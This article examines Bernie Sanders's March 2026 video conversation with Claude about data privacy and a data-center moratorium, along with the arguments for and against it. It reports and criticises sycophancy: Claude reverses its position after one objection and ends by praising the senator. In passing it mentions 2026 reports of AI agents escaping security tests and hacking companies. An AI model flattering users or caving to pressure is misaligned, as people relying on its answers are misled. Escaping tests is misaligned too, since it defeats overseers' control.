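# Bernie Sanders's March 2026 video interview with the chatbot Claude

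## Sanders, Claude and how a chatbot produces an answer

On 19 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, published a nine-minute YouTube video titled "I spoke to AI agent Claude". In it he questions Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic, about personal data, privacy, democracy and a possible halt to building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). *AI, Democracy And The Politics Of The Kitchen Table* (Carvão, 2026) describes Sanders at one end of a long, glossy conference table, facing a smartphone in a microphone stand. The room is dark and the music faintly sinister. The caption said that what "an AI agent says about the dangers of AI" was shocking and should wake viewers up. The video had about 2.6 million views five days after publication, according to Aiello (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back*.

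### Sanders's work on AI before the video

Sanders was 84 when he made the video. He calls himself a democratic socialist, caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate and ran for president in 2016 and 2020. He has long focused on the power of the very rich over working people, and his interest in AI began with its effect on jobs. He is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, known as HELP, and in 2025 he had his committee staff study how AI would affect workers.

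*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report published by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff on 6 October 2025, estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimated losses are 47% of jobs for truck drivers, 64% for accountants and 89% for fast food and counter workers. The staff got these numbers by asking ChatGPT, a chatbot from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. They acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objected that the staff had used a chatbot in place of real data and had not spoken to the workers under threat.

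A month later, Sanders wrote in a Guardian op-ed that his report "found" that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost. He left out his staff's caveat and did not mention ChatGPT. He had therefore already presented a chatbot's output to the public as evidence before he interviewed Claude.

That op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, also contains most of the video's themes. Sanders asked whether AI would bring "a massive invasion of our privacy and civil liberties", and whether AI's owners would gain access to every phone call, email and text. He quoted Larry Ellison, the billionaire co-founder of the software company Oracle, predicting that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior". He also described a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, who told him it was only a matter of time before AI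 became smarter than people.

The October report's summary recommends a 32-hour week, a tax on robots and seats for workers on company boards, but not a pause in constructing data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers on 16 December 2025. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). He cited concerns about employment and children's development then, and said a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

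Sanders repeated his call for a moratorium at Stanford University on 20 February 2026, after several days of meetings with technology executives whom he declined to name. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley who shared the stage with him, opposed a moratorium and preferred to "steer" the industry with rules on renewable energy and water. Three days later, when Denver announced its own moratorium, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders issued a statement giving a longer list of reasons, which included land, water, electricity prices, the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and the fear that AI could escape human control, but not privacy. In the video, Sanders raised the moratorium in a conversation about personal data, though he had defended it mainly on other grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that, six days after the video, he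 announced a bill to enact it.

In the months before he interviewed Claude, Sanders had filmed an interview with four researchers who warn about AI, whom Gizmodo names as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jeffrey Ladish. That video, about the threat of superhuman AI, also went viral. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and wrote a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ladish left Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in 2022 to research how AI can evade human control. He founded the nonprofit Palisade Research and later decided that the field had too few people who could explain such findings to the public.

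### Anthropic and Claude

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. The company says that AI could be very dangerous and that it builds AI to make it safer. In the October report and the Guardian op-ed, Sanders had already cited Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

Anthropic makes most of its money by charging for Claude. Individuals and companies pay for subscriptions, and software developers pay to connect their programs to the model through an interface called an API. Mike Masnick emphasizes this in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), because selling access to a chatbot is a different business from selling advertising. What Anthropic does with its users' data is a separate question.

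Sanders used Claude's voice mode, a feature of the phone app. The user speaks, the model produces a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. To Aiello, it sounded like a young woman, "complete with slight vocal fry". One commenter on Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), which included a copy of the video, had hardly used AI. They wondered whether Claude really took a breath between "thoughts", and wrote that the video had shaken them up. The voice makes the exchange feel like testimony from a person, though the same words could have appeared as text on the screen.

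### From training text to reply

The program behind Claude is a large language model. Its developers start with an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, many facts and common patterns of argument, since all of these help predict how a text continues. It also learns what people have written about data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information), Facebook and Bernie Sanders.

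At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor conversation partner. Developers therefore train it further on preferences. Judges see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The judges are people or, for part of the work at Anthropic, other models that apply a written set of principles. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a function, r, that gives any answer a score. A common method assumes that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a larger gap in scores makes the judge more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the model until it tends to produce answers with high scores.

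This second stage makes chatbots helpful and polite. It can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want, making them less accurate or balanced. The judges are human, or imitate humans, and people like to hear that they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers are equally accurate and that judges choose the one that agrees with the user 60 times out of 100. The formula above then gives that answer a score about 0.4 higher. Training a model toward high scores therefore teaches it to agree with users, even though nobody decided to reward agreement.

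Masnick calls sycophancy one of the best-documented problems in the field and notes that Anthropic itself has published papers on reducing it. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers in a Stanford study measured it by running nearly 12,000 social prompts through 11 leading models, including Claude. They also found that people who got a single affirming reply about their own bad behavior became less willing to take responsibility for it and more convinced that they were right. The study dealt with personal conduct and quarrels. It gives reason to suspect sycophancy in Sanders's interview, but it can't be used to determine how much there was.

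Agreement alone does not prove sycophancy. Users are sometimes right, and a useful model changes its answer after a good objection. Masnick's summary, that a chatbot "is a mirror, not a source", goes too far as a description of the mechanism, because judges also mark down wrong answers. The video includes a counterexample from when Sanders first asked about a moratorium and Claude leaned toward targeted privacy rules instead.

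Training is over by the time anyone opens the app. What happens next is simpler than the staging of the video suggests. When Sanders finishes a question, the model receives one long text. At the top is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model gets before the conversation starts and that a viewer does not see. The conversation so far follows, with the new question at the end. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text before it picks the next. If s is the system prompt, c the conversation and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the reply, then

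P(reply | s, c) = P(y₁ | s, c) × P(y₂ | s, c, y₁) × P(y₃ | s, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Everything to the right of the vertical bars can change the answer, including the question's wording, any assumption built into it, and who appears to be asking. Claude addresses Sanders as "Senator", so his identity was somewhere in that text. Decades of his speeches and interviews are on the public web, and his name alone is enough to make some continuations more likely than others. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* says Claude drew on a mass of data about the senator to work out what he would like to hear, but his name can influence the answer without any such process. The model also usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a somewhat different answer on a second try.

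Viewers cannot check much of what goes into the formula. In the ordinary app, Anthropic writes the system prompt, but users can add standing instructions, and developers who use the API can write the whole prompt. Sanders's team could also have talked to Claude before the part of the conversation that appears in the video. Masnick saw no sign that they had primed it, but also no information that would rule it out. The phone on the stand is weak evidence at best that they used the ordinary app. Priming is not needed to explain what viewers heard, because a known questioner asking pointed questions already gives Claude a good deal of context.

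Claude has no access to Anthropic's records, such as its customer database, contracts or internal email, when it answers a question. Its statements about Anthropic or any other company come from its training text, whatever Anthropic chose to put into the training or the system prompt, and the conversation. If the app lets Claude search the web, it can also use the results, which are pages anyone could read. When a chatbot explains why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer.

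Claude's statements about data collection could still be true, since much of the public writing on the subject is accurate and a model can summarize it well. But Claude was in no position to confess anything on behalf of its maker. Its answers were not inside information but roughly a summary of published reporting, which viewers could check for themselves.

### Chatbot or agent

Sanders called Claude an "AI agent" in the title and the caption, and reviewers corrected him. Unlike a chatbot, which converses, an AI agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with tools over many steps. It might search files, run programs or send messages, then look at the results and decide what to do next. Gizmodo called the term not quite right, since Sanders was talking to a large language model through a chatbot interface. Masnick was harsher and compared it to a senator holding hearings on technology and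 repeatedly calling the internet "the email".

They are right about the video, in which Claude only talks. But Masnick's statement that Claude is a chatbot and not an agent is a little too simple, because whether Claude acts as an agent depends on how it is set up, not on the model. Anthropic sells the same models in products that work as agents, for instance to write software.

The word "agent" makes very little difference to the argument about privacy, since whether companies build detailed profiles of people doesn't depend on what the program describing the practice is called. The slip matters more for how the video comes across. "Agent" may suggest a program that acts on its own and has firsthand knowledge, which makes the caption's promise of a shocking disclosure more believable than it should be. The distinction between agents and chatbots also matters for Sanders's other worry, the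 loss of human control. According to the machine-written summary in Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), experts told him at a panel in April 2026 that the core technical danger came from autonomous agents, not current chatbots.

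## What was said in the nine minutes

The video lasts 9 minutes and 18 seconds, according to ChatYT's *Bernie vs. Claude*, a machine-written summary. *I was being naive* (2026), a blog post drafted by Mike Bailey's Claude-based AI assistant and reviewed by Bailey, counts eight exchanges, an average of about 70 seconds each. Bailey and the assistant transcribed the conversation and posted the transcript on GitHub. Among the press accounts, Techdirt printed the longest word-for-word passages, while other outlets quoted more loosely.

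A month later, Sanders told Bobic and Larreal (2026), reporters for the news outlet NOTUS, that he had tried the chatbot because people can't understand the subject without getting a sense of the technology. The video's caption, which Vox Populi reproduced, had instead described a conversation about AI "collecting massive amounts of personal data" and the use of that data to violate privacy rights.

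### Personal data and profit

Sanders begins, "Claude, this is Senator Bernie Sanders." RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) compares his slow, deliberate delivery to that of a senator chairing a hearing. He then asks both how much of the information "that AI collects" is in use and "what would surprise the American people" about how it is gathered. His wording implies that AI collects the information and that the answer will be surprising.

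Claude immediately accepts the second assumption and says that this "would probably shock most Americans". It says companies are collecting data "from everywhere", including browsing history, location, purchases, searches and even how long someone pauses on a web page. The companies feed this data into AI systems, which build a detailed profile of each person. People click "agree" on terms of service without reading them, and according to the International Business Times, Claude adds that most "have no idea" that companies combine their data across thousands of sources. The Mary Sue's *‘You really can’t’* reports that the profiles then help decide which ads people see, which prices they get and what comes first in their social media feeds.

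Claude does not say which companies it means. Sanders had asked what AI collects, but Claude answered that companies collect the data and use AI to analyze it. Masnick asks who "they" are. In his view, the description fits data brokers, advertising technology firms and some social media companies, but not Anthropic. Several press summaries were more specific than Claude's answer. The International Business Times, for example, wrote that the exchange was about how "AI companies" collect browsing history and location, although Claude had only said "companies".

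According to The Mary Sue, Sanders next asks, "Why is all of this information being collected? What's the goal here?", though he thinks most Americans already know the answer. Claude replies, "Money, Senator, it's fundamentally about profit." The Daily Dot notes that Sanders chuckles. The accounts disagree about who says "What's the goal here?" RedState attributes it to Sanders, while Aiello has Claude asking it rhetorically before answering.

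Claude then explains how companies make money from a profile. A company that knows a lot about someone can show that person the ads most likely to work. It can also charge two customers different prices for the same product based on their data, a practice known as surveillance pricing. Claude calls this "manipulating consumer behavior".

Claude then turns from shopping to politics, saying that campaigns use the same data and the same AI to work out which messages will persuade a particular person. It adds that data brokers buy and sell information about millions of Americans without their knowledge. Apart from campaigns and data brokers, the answer still refers to companies in general, but Aiello summarizes its complaint about manipulation as one about AI companies.

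### Voters with specific vulnerabilities

Sanders takes up the point about campaigns and asks Claude how AI and profiling could affect democracy. Claude answers that profiling "poses a real threat to democracy" because it makes microtargeting possible on an unprecedented scale. Microtargeting means sending narrow groups, or even single people, different messages based on their profiles.

In Claude's account, a campaign uses profiles to find voters with "incredibly specific vulnerabilities", such as financial anxiety, distrust of institutions or social isolation. The campaign then writes a message to exploit each weakness and sends it only to the people who have it, so the wider public never sees it. One voter might get a message about protecting jobs while another gets one that stirs up fear of immigration. Claude says the two end up "living in different information worlds", and that this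 loss of a shared reality undermines the democratic process.

In this answer, Claude describes politicians and their campaigns using AI to manipulate voters. It does not accuse the companies that develop AI models of targeting voters, at least in the passages that the International Business Times and The Mary Sue quote. According to ChatYT's machine-written summary, Sanders also raised foreign interference in elections, but such a summary is weak evidence, and the press accounts don't mention the topic.

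### Whether people can trust AI companies

The next question is explicitly about AI companies. Sanders says that some people put a great deal of faith in chatbots, then asks how the public can trust AI companies to protect privacy "when they use people's personal information to make money". He takes for granted that the companies make money this way.

Claude treats it as a contradiction that people are being asked to trust companies "whose entire business model depends on extracting value from your personal ...". It then says, "How do you trust that? You really can't."

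Sanders had asked about AI companies, so Claude's answer presumably covers Anthropic, but in the passages that The Mary Sue quotes, Claude neither names Anthropic nor makes an exception for it. Claude refers to the companies in the third person and doesn't say that it collects any data itself. Gizmodo nevertheless wrote that Claude, when asked about privacy by someone it thinks is Sanders, will "cop to collecting massive amounts of data", which makes the answer sound more like a confession than the quoted passages do.

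### The moratorium and the reversal

Sanders then asks whether a moratorium on new AI data centers would be a sensible way to give lawmakers time to write privacy and safety rules. He seems to have said that the technology is moving very fast, because Claude tells him he is right that the speed "is outpacing our ability to regulate it".

Claude calls this "a really tough question" and gives arguments on both sides. A moratorium would allow time for privacy protections, transparency requirements and ways to hold companies accountable. But Claude says "the more targeted approach might be stronger" and that lawmakers could impose strict data rules right away. Companies would need people's explicit consent, would have to be open about what they do with people's data, and could use only certain data to train AI. People would have the right to see their information and have it deleted. Claude says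 this would protect privacy without "freezing innovation".

Some of these rules would apply to any company that holds personal data, while others, such as limits on training data, matter only to companies that train models. Sanders asked about a halt to new data centers, but Claude compares its rules with a broader pause on "all AI development". Companies could keep developing AI in their existing data centers under the moratorium Sanders wants.

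Sanders objects that AI companies, "as I'm sure you're aware", are putting hundreds of millions of dollars into politics to stop exactly the safeguards that Claude has listed. He grants that Claude "may be right" that such rules would be better, but says "it ain't going to happen", at least not soon. He then asks again whether, "given that reality", a moratorium makes sense "so we can slow up the process".

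The International Business Times left out the words in which Sanders grants that Claude may be right and did not mark the cut, so he seems to reject Claude's proposal outright. The same article gives examples of the spending he was talking about. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI regulation. Meta set aside tens of millions more for its own committee. Sanders names neither example in the objection as Techdirt prints it.

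Claude answers, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." It says that waiting for the right safeguards isn't realistic when companies spend that much to block regulation, and only gives them time to entrench their power and collect more data. So it calls a moratorium "a pragmatic response to that problem". According to the fuller quotation in Aiello, a moratorium would give lawmakers "actual leverage" to demand protections before the companies expand further. Claude says "the safeguards won't happen" without that pressure.

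The companies in this answer are clearly AI companies, because Sanders has just said so. The word "naive" comes from Claude. When Masnick later questioned Claude about the video, he said Sanders had called it naive, but the objection Masnick printed doesn't contain the word.

Claude argues for legal protections for personal data both before and after it reverses its position on a moratorium. In its first answer, it says a moratorium would allow time to put them in place, but it favors passing them directly, without a pause. After the objection, it presents the moratorium as the way to get them passed.

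### The closing answer

Claude returns to democracy in its final remarks, saying that privacy "isn't just a personal issue" but "a democracy issue". It says that companies and governments that hold detailed profiles of millions of people have power over them in ways most Americans don't fully grasp, and that this affects "whether democracy actually works". It finishes by praising Sanders: "That's why I think your focus on this is so important, Senator".

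Here Claude describes governments as well as companies as holding profiles, and again doesn't say which companies it means. The Daily Dot presents the praise as Claude's conclusion but doesn't give the question that led to it. RedState quotes the sentence about power soon after the answer about profit and doesn't discuss the moratorium, so where that sentence came in the interview is less certain than the order of the main topics.

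The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* reports that Claude also described uses of AI that could eliminate people's jobs. The other press accounts don't mention this. Job losses are central to Sanders's speeches and op-eds on AI, and the magazine may have confused the video with these.

### What viewers cannot see

The video does not show the system prompt, any standing instructions or any earlier part of the conversation. Some of the Reddit users Aiello quotes suspected that Sanders's staff had given Claude material beforehand, while others thought his introduction was enough to steer the answers.

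Claude never expresses any doubt that it is talking to a senator. When Bailey replayed the same questions, Claude said at the start that it couldn't verify who was asking. The difference could have come from hidden instructions in Sanders's conversation, but also from the voice mode, a different model or chance.

The exact model is uncertain too. Viewers identified it as a Sonnet model, and some criticized Sanders for not using Opus. Aiello describes Sonnet as cheaper and faster and Opus as the most powerful type of Claude. Anthropic has released several versions under each name, so someone trying to repeat the conversation wouldn't know which Sonnet to use. It is also unclear whether Claude could search the web while it answered.

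Eight exchanges fit easily into nine minutes, so the published video could show the whole conversation, but Sanders's team could have cut a pause, a caveat or an entire exchange. They could also have recorded the conversation more than once and published the take they liked best. The same questions might have produced a milder answer in one take and "I was being naive" in another. An unedited recording and the chat history from the app would settle most of this.

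## The case for the video

Few of the video's defenders claimed that Claude had uncovered anything, so the hidden system prompt and the possible cuts matter less to them than one might expect. Gizmodo, which was broadly on Sanders's side, said that none of the answers were groundbreaking. Like most of the video's supporters, it defended the video on other grounds.

### Accurate answers in plain words

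The shortest defense is Schneier's *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), a blog post with one sentence of text: "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues." Bruce Schneier is an American security expert who has written about surveillance and privacy for decades. He gave no reasons, so readers have only his judgment to go on, but he already knew the subject and could tell whether Claude's answers were right without knowing how it produced them.

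Several of his readers objected that Claude knew who was asking. One wondered what it would have told someone equally prominent at the other end of the political spectrum. Knowing who was asking may explain Claude's answers, but it doesn't show that any of them were wrong.

Schneier's sentence does not commit him to a moratorium. Two months later, he and Nathan E. Sanders responded to another of the senator's proposals, a sovereign wealth fund that would give the public half ownership of the larger AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they agreed with the senator that the concentration of power and wealth among technology oligarchs is the most urgent risk from AI, but wrote that they had reached a "vastly different conclusion" about what to do. One can consistently think that Claude described the problem well and that the senator has the wrong remedy.

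Other admirers took Claude's accuracy on trust. The Mary Sue called the conversation "honest yet unsettling". *Bernie Sanders, “I spoke to AI agent Claude* (2026), a post on the website of a writing course at Eastern Michigan University, called the answers thorough and "presumably factual", which suggests that its writer had not checked them. Such praise adds little to Schneier's as evidence that the answers were accurate, but it is better evidence that they were clear. The Mary Sue's writer, who is not a privacy specialist, retold Claude's account of profiling and microtargeting without much trouble and drew a practical lesson from it under the heading "Don't use AI to vent".

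A member of the Privacy Guides forum posted the video in a thread titled *Sen. Bernie Sanders has chilling conversation about privacy with Anthropic's AI agent*, hoping it would change the minds of people who embrace AI but suspecting it wouldn't. The member also quoted an article by a writer called The Tech Pencil, who credited Claude with explaining profiling, microtargeting, lobbying and the "collapse of informed consent". The point about lobbying came from Sanders, but the video does cover all these topics in nine minutes of ordinary speech.

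Claude's answers were vague about which companies collect the data, and Masnick thought this would lead to bad laws. One of his readers defended the vagueness in the comments on Techdirt. The reader argued that if the goal is a comprehensive privacy law that bans certain practices for everyone, it matters less whether a data broker, a social network or an AI company collects the data. The reader added that Techdirt doesn't usually insist on the distinction either when it discusses such laws. This is a good reply for general rules on collecting and selling data, but it doesn't help a viewer decide whether to trust Anthropic, and it doesn't support a moratorium, which would apply only to AI data centers.

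### Making data collection visible

Data collection is hard to show on film because it happens on servers, and most people see only a box asking for their consent. Perry Bacon wrote in The New Republic that Sanders was trying to dramatize the technology "by having the bot itself explain its enormous powers". Bacon noted that the senator had been giving speeches about oligarchy to crowds of thousands a year earlier, whereas his "most noteworthy move" in 2026 was to sit in a dark room and ask Claude questions.

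Hayward made a similar point in *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle* (New Statesman, 2026), calling the scene "political theatre" that pitted man against machine and the people against the oligarchy. He thought Sanders was trying to impose a story on a technology that many other politicians had regarded with bemusement or "dollar signs in their eyes".

The interview format added detail that Sanders's own writing on AI lacks. His Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, gives privacy one short paragraph, which says that companies have collected personal information for decades and that AI can now analyze it with unprecedented speed. *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI* (2026), which he published in The Nation less than three weeks after the video, lists the "total invasion of privacy" as one of seven dangers. Both pieces are clear,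 but neither has anything as concrete as Claude's remark that companies record how long someone pauses on a web page. The nine-minute conversation had room for examples, and its staging gave people a reason to listen.

In his May 2026 essay for Forbes, Carvão paid more attention to the person asking. He described Sanders as speaking "in the cadence of a public servant asking questions on behalf of constituents" about "the data trails of everyday life" and how they can shape what people see, buy, believe and vote for. This helps to explain why Sanders asked things he already knew, such as why companies collect this information. These are leading questions if the aim is to find something out, but interviewers often ask them so that the audience can hear a subject explained in simple words.

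The conversation also let people hear what a modern chatbot sounds like. The Eastern Michigan course post praised the mixture of "political messaging with a demonstration of how AI works", and noted that Sanders seemed able to steer Claude toward his own views. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the whole point was to show that AI is "manipulative and manipulated". On that reading, Claude's sudden reversal on the moratorium is the most instructive moment in the video. But Sanders gave no hint that this was his purpose. In his caption, he told viewers to be shocked by what Claude said and didn't mention how easily it had changed its mind. Even so, some viewers evidently learned from the video how easily a chatbot can be swayed.

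### Putting Anthropic on the spot

Gizmodo thought it "at least somewhat interesting" to get Claude on record because it predicted that Congress would almost certainly call Dario Amodei to explain how his company operates and trains its models. Someone could then read Claude's words back to him, and he would have to say either that his company's product gives out bad information or that its answers had been more candid than his own.

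The hearing is easy to imagine. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reports that Amodei warned a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons. Late in 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security asked him to testify about a Chinese espionage campaign that had used Claude, as Keegan reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei asked to testify before Congress about Claude-powered Chinese cyberattack*. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI to ask how their AI agents had escaped from security tests and hacked other companies, and they also wanted Congress to hold hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). All three cases were about security, however, and a committee interested in escaped agents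 may not spend much time on a video about browsing history.

Amodei would also have more than two possible answers. Most of what Claude said was about "companies" in general, so he could say it fairly describes data brokers and advertisers but that Anthropic does something else. That wouldn't work as well for "You really can't", because Sanders had asked specifically about trusting AI companies. Amodei would have to accept that answer, explain why his company is an exception, or say that Claude got it wrong, which would be awkward because Anthropic charges people for Claude's answers.

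This argument is stronger than it may first appear because it doesn't require Claude to know anything about Anthropic. Anthropic is responsible for what its product tells a senator, just as a car company is responsible for a faulty speedometer, and a false or flattering answer would be as embarrassing as a true one. Gizmodo could therefore concede that Claude had probably tailored its answers to Sanders, and that presenting them as insider knowledge was "a bit much", without giving up its point.

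### A subject few politicians were raising

Gizmodo also called Sanders "one of the few Democrats actually bothering to lead on AI". Sanders has said that his colleagues' silence on AI got him started. In Drummond's *Bernie Sanders Saw This Coming* (2026), an interview for WIRED, Sanders recalled asking around the Senate whether anyone was talking or thinking about AI and finding "no discussion at all". He described himself as an "anti-nerd" who has trouble with his television at home, but said "somebody has got to" take up the issue.

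That is somewhat exaggerated, since senators of both parties had expressed alarm about AI at the 2023 hearing where Amodei spoke. Sanders's point about legislation is stronger. In June 2026, he complained that there had still not been "one significant piece of legislation passed", in a clip broadcast in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*.

Sanders attributes his colleagues' silence to money. He told Drummond that most of them were "frightened" rather than stupid, because a member who speaks up can expect millions of dollars in attack ads. Faiz Shakir, one of his political advisers, gave The New Republic the same explanation for the silence among Democrats, and said that the industry's spending in their primaries was "out of control". Hayward thought there were other reasons: war and Donald Trump had crowded out the subject, nobody could predict what AI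 would do, and much of the cultural left had preferred to sneer at chatbots for their spelling mistakes.

A politician who raises a subject imperfectly may still be doing something useful if hardly anyone else is raising it. Bacon thought that the moratorium bill had little chance of passing and that Sanders was "less trying to pass legislation than simply start a conversation". Sanders told him much the same thing, saying "We need to have that kind of discussion" about how AI could improve life for everyone and not only for a handful of billionaires. A video with weak evidence can still start a discussion if people watch it and argue about it.

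By September 2026 Sanders was more hopeful about his colleagues, a change he discussed with NPR in Fadel's *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call' on AI* (2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in July that their agents had broken out of tests, and those disclosures probably did more to alert Congress than his March conversation with Claude about privacy.

The silence of other politicians is a good reason for Sanders to talk about AI and privacy, but a weaker reason to do so with a chatbot. His earlier video with human researchers had also gone viral, and he could have made another with people who study data brokers.

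### Claude as a witness against its maker

What a chatbot offers that a privacy researcher can't is the appearance of a confession. Much of the shock that Sanders's caption promised comes from who is speaking. None of the defenders wrote out the reasoning behind this, and the clearest version comes from a critic. Techdirt's Masnick took the video to imply that even the AI admits what AI companies are doing, and asked sarcastically, "If that doesn't convince you, what will?" Set out in steps, the argument is:

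1. A witness who speaks against its maker's interest is believable.
2. Claude is such a witness, since it criticized AI companies and Anthropic made it.
3. Therefore Claude is believable.

The first premise adapts a sensible rule about people. American courts generally refuse to hear secondhand statements, but Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for some statements against the speaker's interest when the speaker can't testify. The statement must be so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

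Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee who knows the facts would publicly accuse her company of misusing data 20% of the time if it was doing so, and 1% of the time if it wasn't. Her accusation would then make the odds that the company is guilty 20 times higher. She is a good witness because she knows the facts and because the risk to her job discourages her from making a false accusation.

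The second premise holds only if Claude resembles this employee. Critics reply that a chatbot is not a witness at all. Even if it is one, Claude has no job or money to lose, so the argument has to treat Anthropic's interest as Claude's own. One commenter on Vox Populi treated the two interests as the same, writing that an end to AI was something "Claude and its creators are unlikely to approve".

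Most of Claude's answers also probably did not hurt Anthropic. Claude mainly attacked companies that collect data to sell advertising, which is not how Anthropic makes its money. Masnick points out that Anthropic had just run television advertisements during the Super Bowl mocking AI companies that build advertising profiles. Claude's answers on that subject roughly matched the message of those advertisements.

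A call for regulation isn't much of a betrayal of Anthropic either. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down". PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that by December he was again asking the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every leading AI company. These statements came after the video and concern the safety of powerful models more than privacy, but they make it hard to argue that Claude must have been telling the truth because Anthropic would never want anyone to hear such things.

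Two of Claude's statements fit the premise better. "You really can't" would be bad for any company that asks customers to share their thoughts with a chatbot. Support for a moratorium goes more clearly against Anthropic's interest, since the company needs data centers to train and run Claude. But Claude supported the moratorium only after Sanders objected to its first answer.

Some of the video's supporters treat Claude's answers as evidence. "Bernie is right. Claude is right", one commenter on Vox Populi wrote. Another, a writer who said that Anthropic had committed to reimburse them for five titles, was encouraged by the reversal, "provided it hasn't been misrepresented or manipulated", and wanted legislators to act on what Claude and Sanders had agreed. The Tech Pencil also appealed to Claude's authority, calling it the most advanced AI model in the world, though it probably wasn't even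 Anthropic's most powerful.

Schneier doesn't need the argument, because he judged the answers himself. Gizmodo's point depends only on the fact that Anthropic made the product. Bacon's point about drama and Carvão's about the questioner would still hold if Claude had been reading from a script, although the drama would have less effect on viewers who knew. Sanders made the same case about privacy in the Wall Street Journal and The Nation without citing Claude. One Vox Populi commenter did not trust the chatbot and thought it was doing "the bidding of its creator" while trying to please the customer, but was still glad that Sanders was "asking some hard questions".

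## The case against the video

A Vox Populi commenter accused Claude of both doing its creator's bidding and trying to please the customer. Many critics of the video make only one of these accusations, and those who make both rarely notice that they conflict. Claude would have given a different senator different answers if it was telling Sanders what he wanted to hear, but much the same answers if it was speaking for Anthropic.

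### Answers that follow the questions

Masnick makes the first accusation at the greatest length, in Techdirt. He describes a large language model as a text prediction system designed to be helpful, relevant and "(obsequiously) agreeable", and says its answers therefore depend on how the user frames the question. He argues that Sanders got alarming answers because he asked alarming questions, and that Claude "immediately folded" when Sanders objected to the one answer he disliked. Masnick concludes that the interview is not evidence for Sanders's views.

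Masnick writes that the big AI companies are building increasingly detailed profiles of people from their chatbot conversations, and that this worry was part of the reason he helped write a manifesto called Resonant Computing. But he objects that Sanders asked the wrong source, because finding out how companies store conversations, train on them or combine them with other data requires studying the companies. He also thinks the video does harm, partly because it lumps different industries together and partly because passing off a chatbot's agreement as support for a policy "actively undermines anyone trying to do serious work on AI governance", though he doesn't name anyone whose work has suffered.

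A writer for the conservative site RedState similarly complained that Sanders had treated Claude's answers as "something closer to sworn testimony", when Claude had only repeated a familiar argument "with better lighting". The writer feared that the people preparing to regulate AI would stop questioning its answers. The video only partly fits that worry. Sanders let most of the answers pass unchallenged, and his caption called them shocking, but he argued with the one he disliked. His staff's report on jobs, which relied on ChatGPT, is a much better example.

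Even admirers sometimes describe the conversation in a way that supports Masnick's argument. According to The Tech Pencil's summary, quoted in the forum thread *Sen. Bernie Sanders has chilling conversation about privacy*, Claude agreed that regulation was the answer, then that regulation was impossible, and then that only a moratorium was left. The summary is wrong on the first point, because Sanders had asked about a moratorium and Claude brought up targeted rules instead. The other two points are roughly accurate.

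### Masnick's counter-interview

Masnick interviewed Claude himself to show how little such a conversation is worth. He first told Claude that he was writing an article about the video and wanted the interview to show how silly the exercise was. Then he asked six questions.

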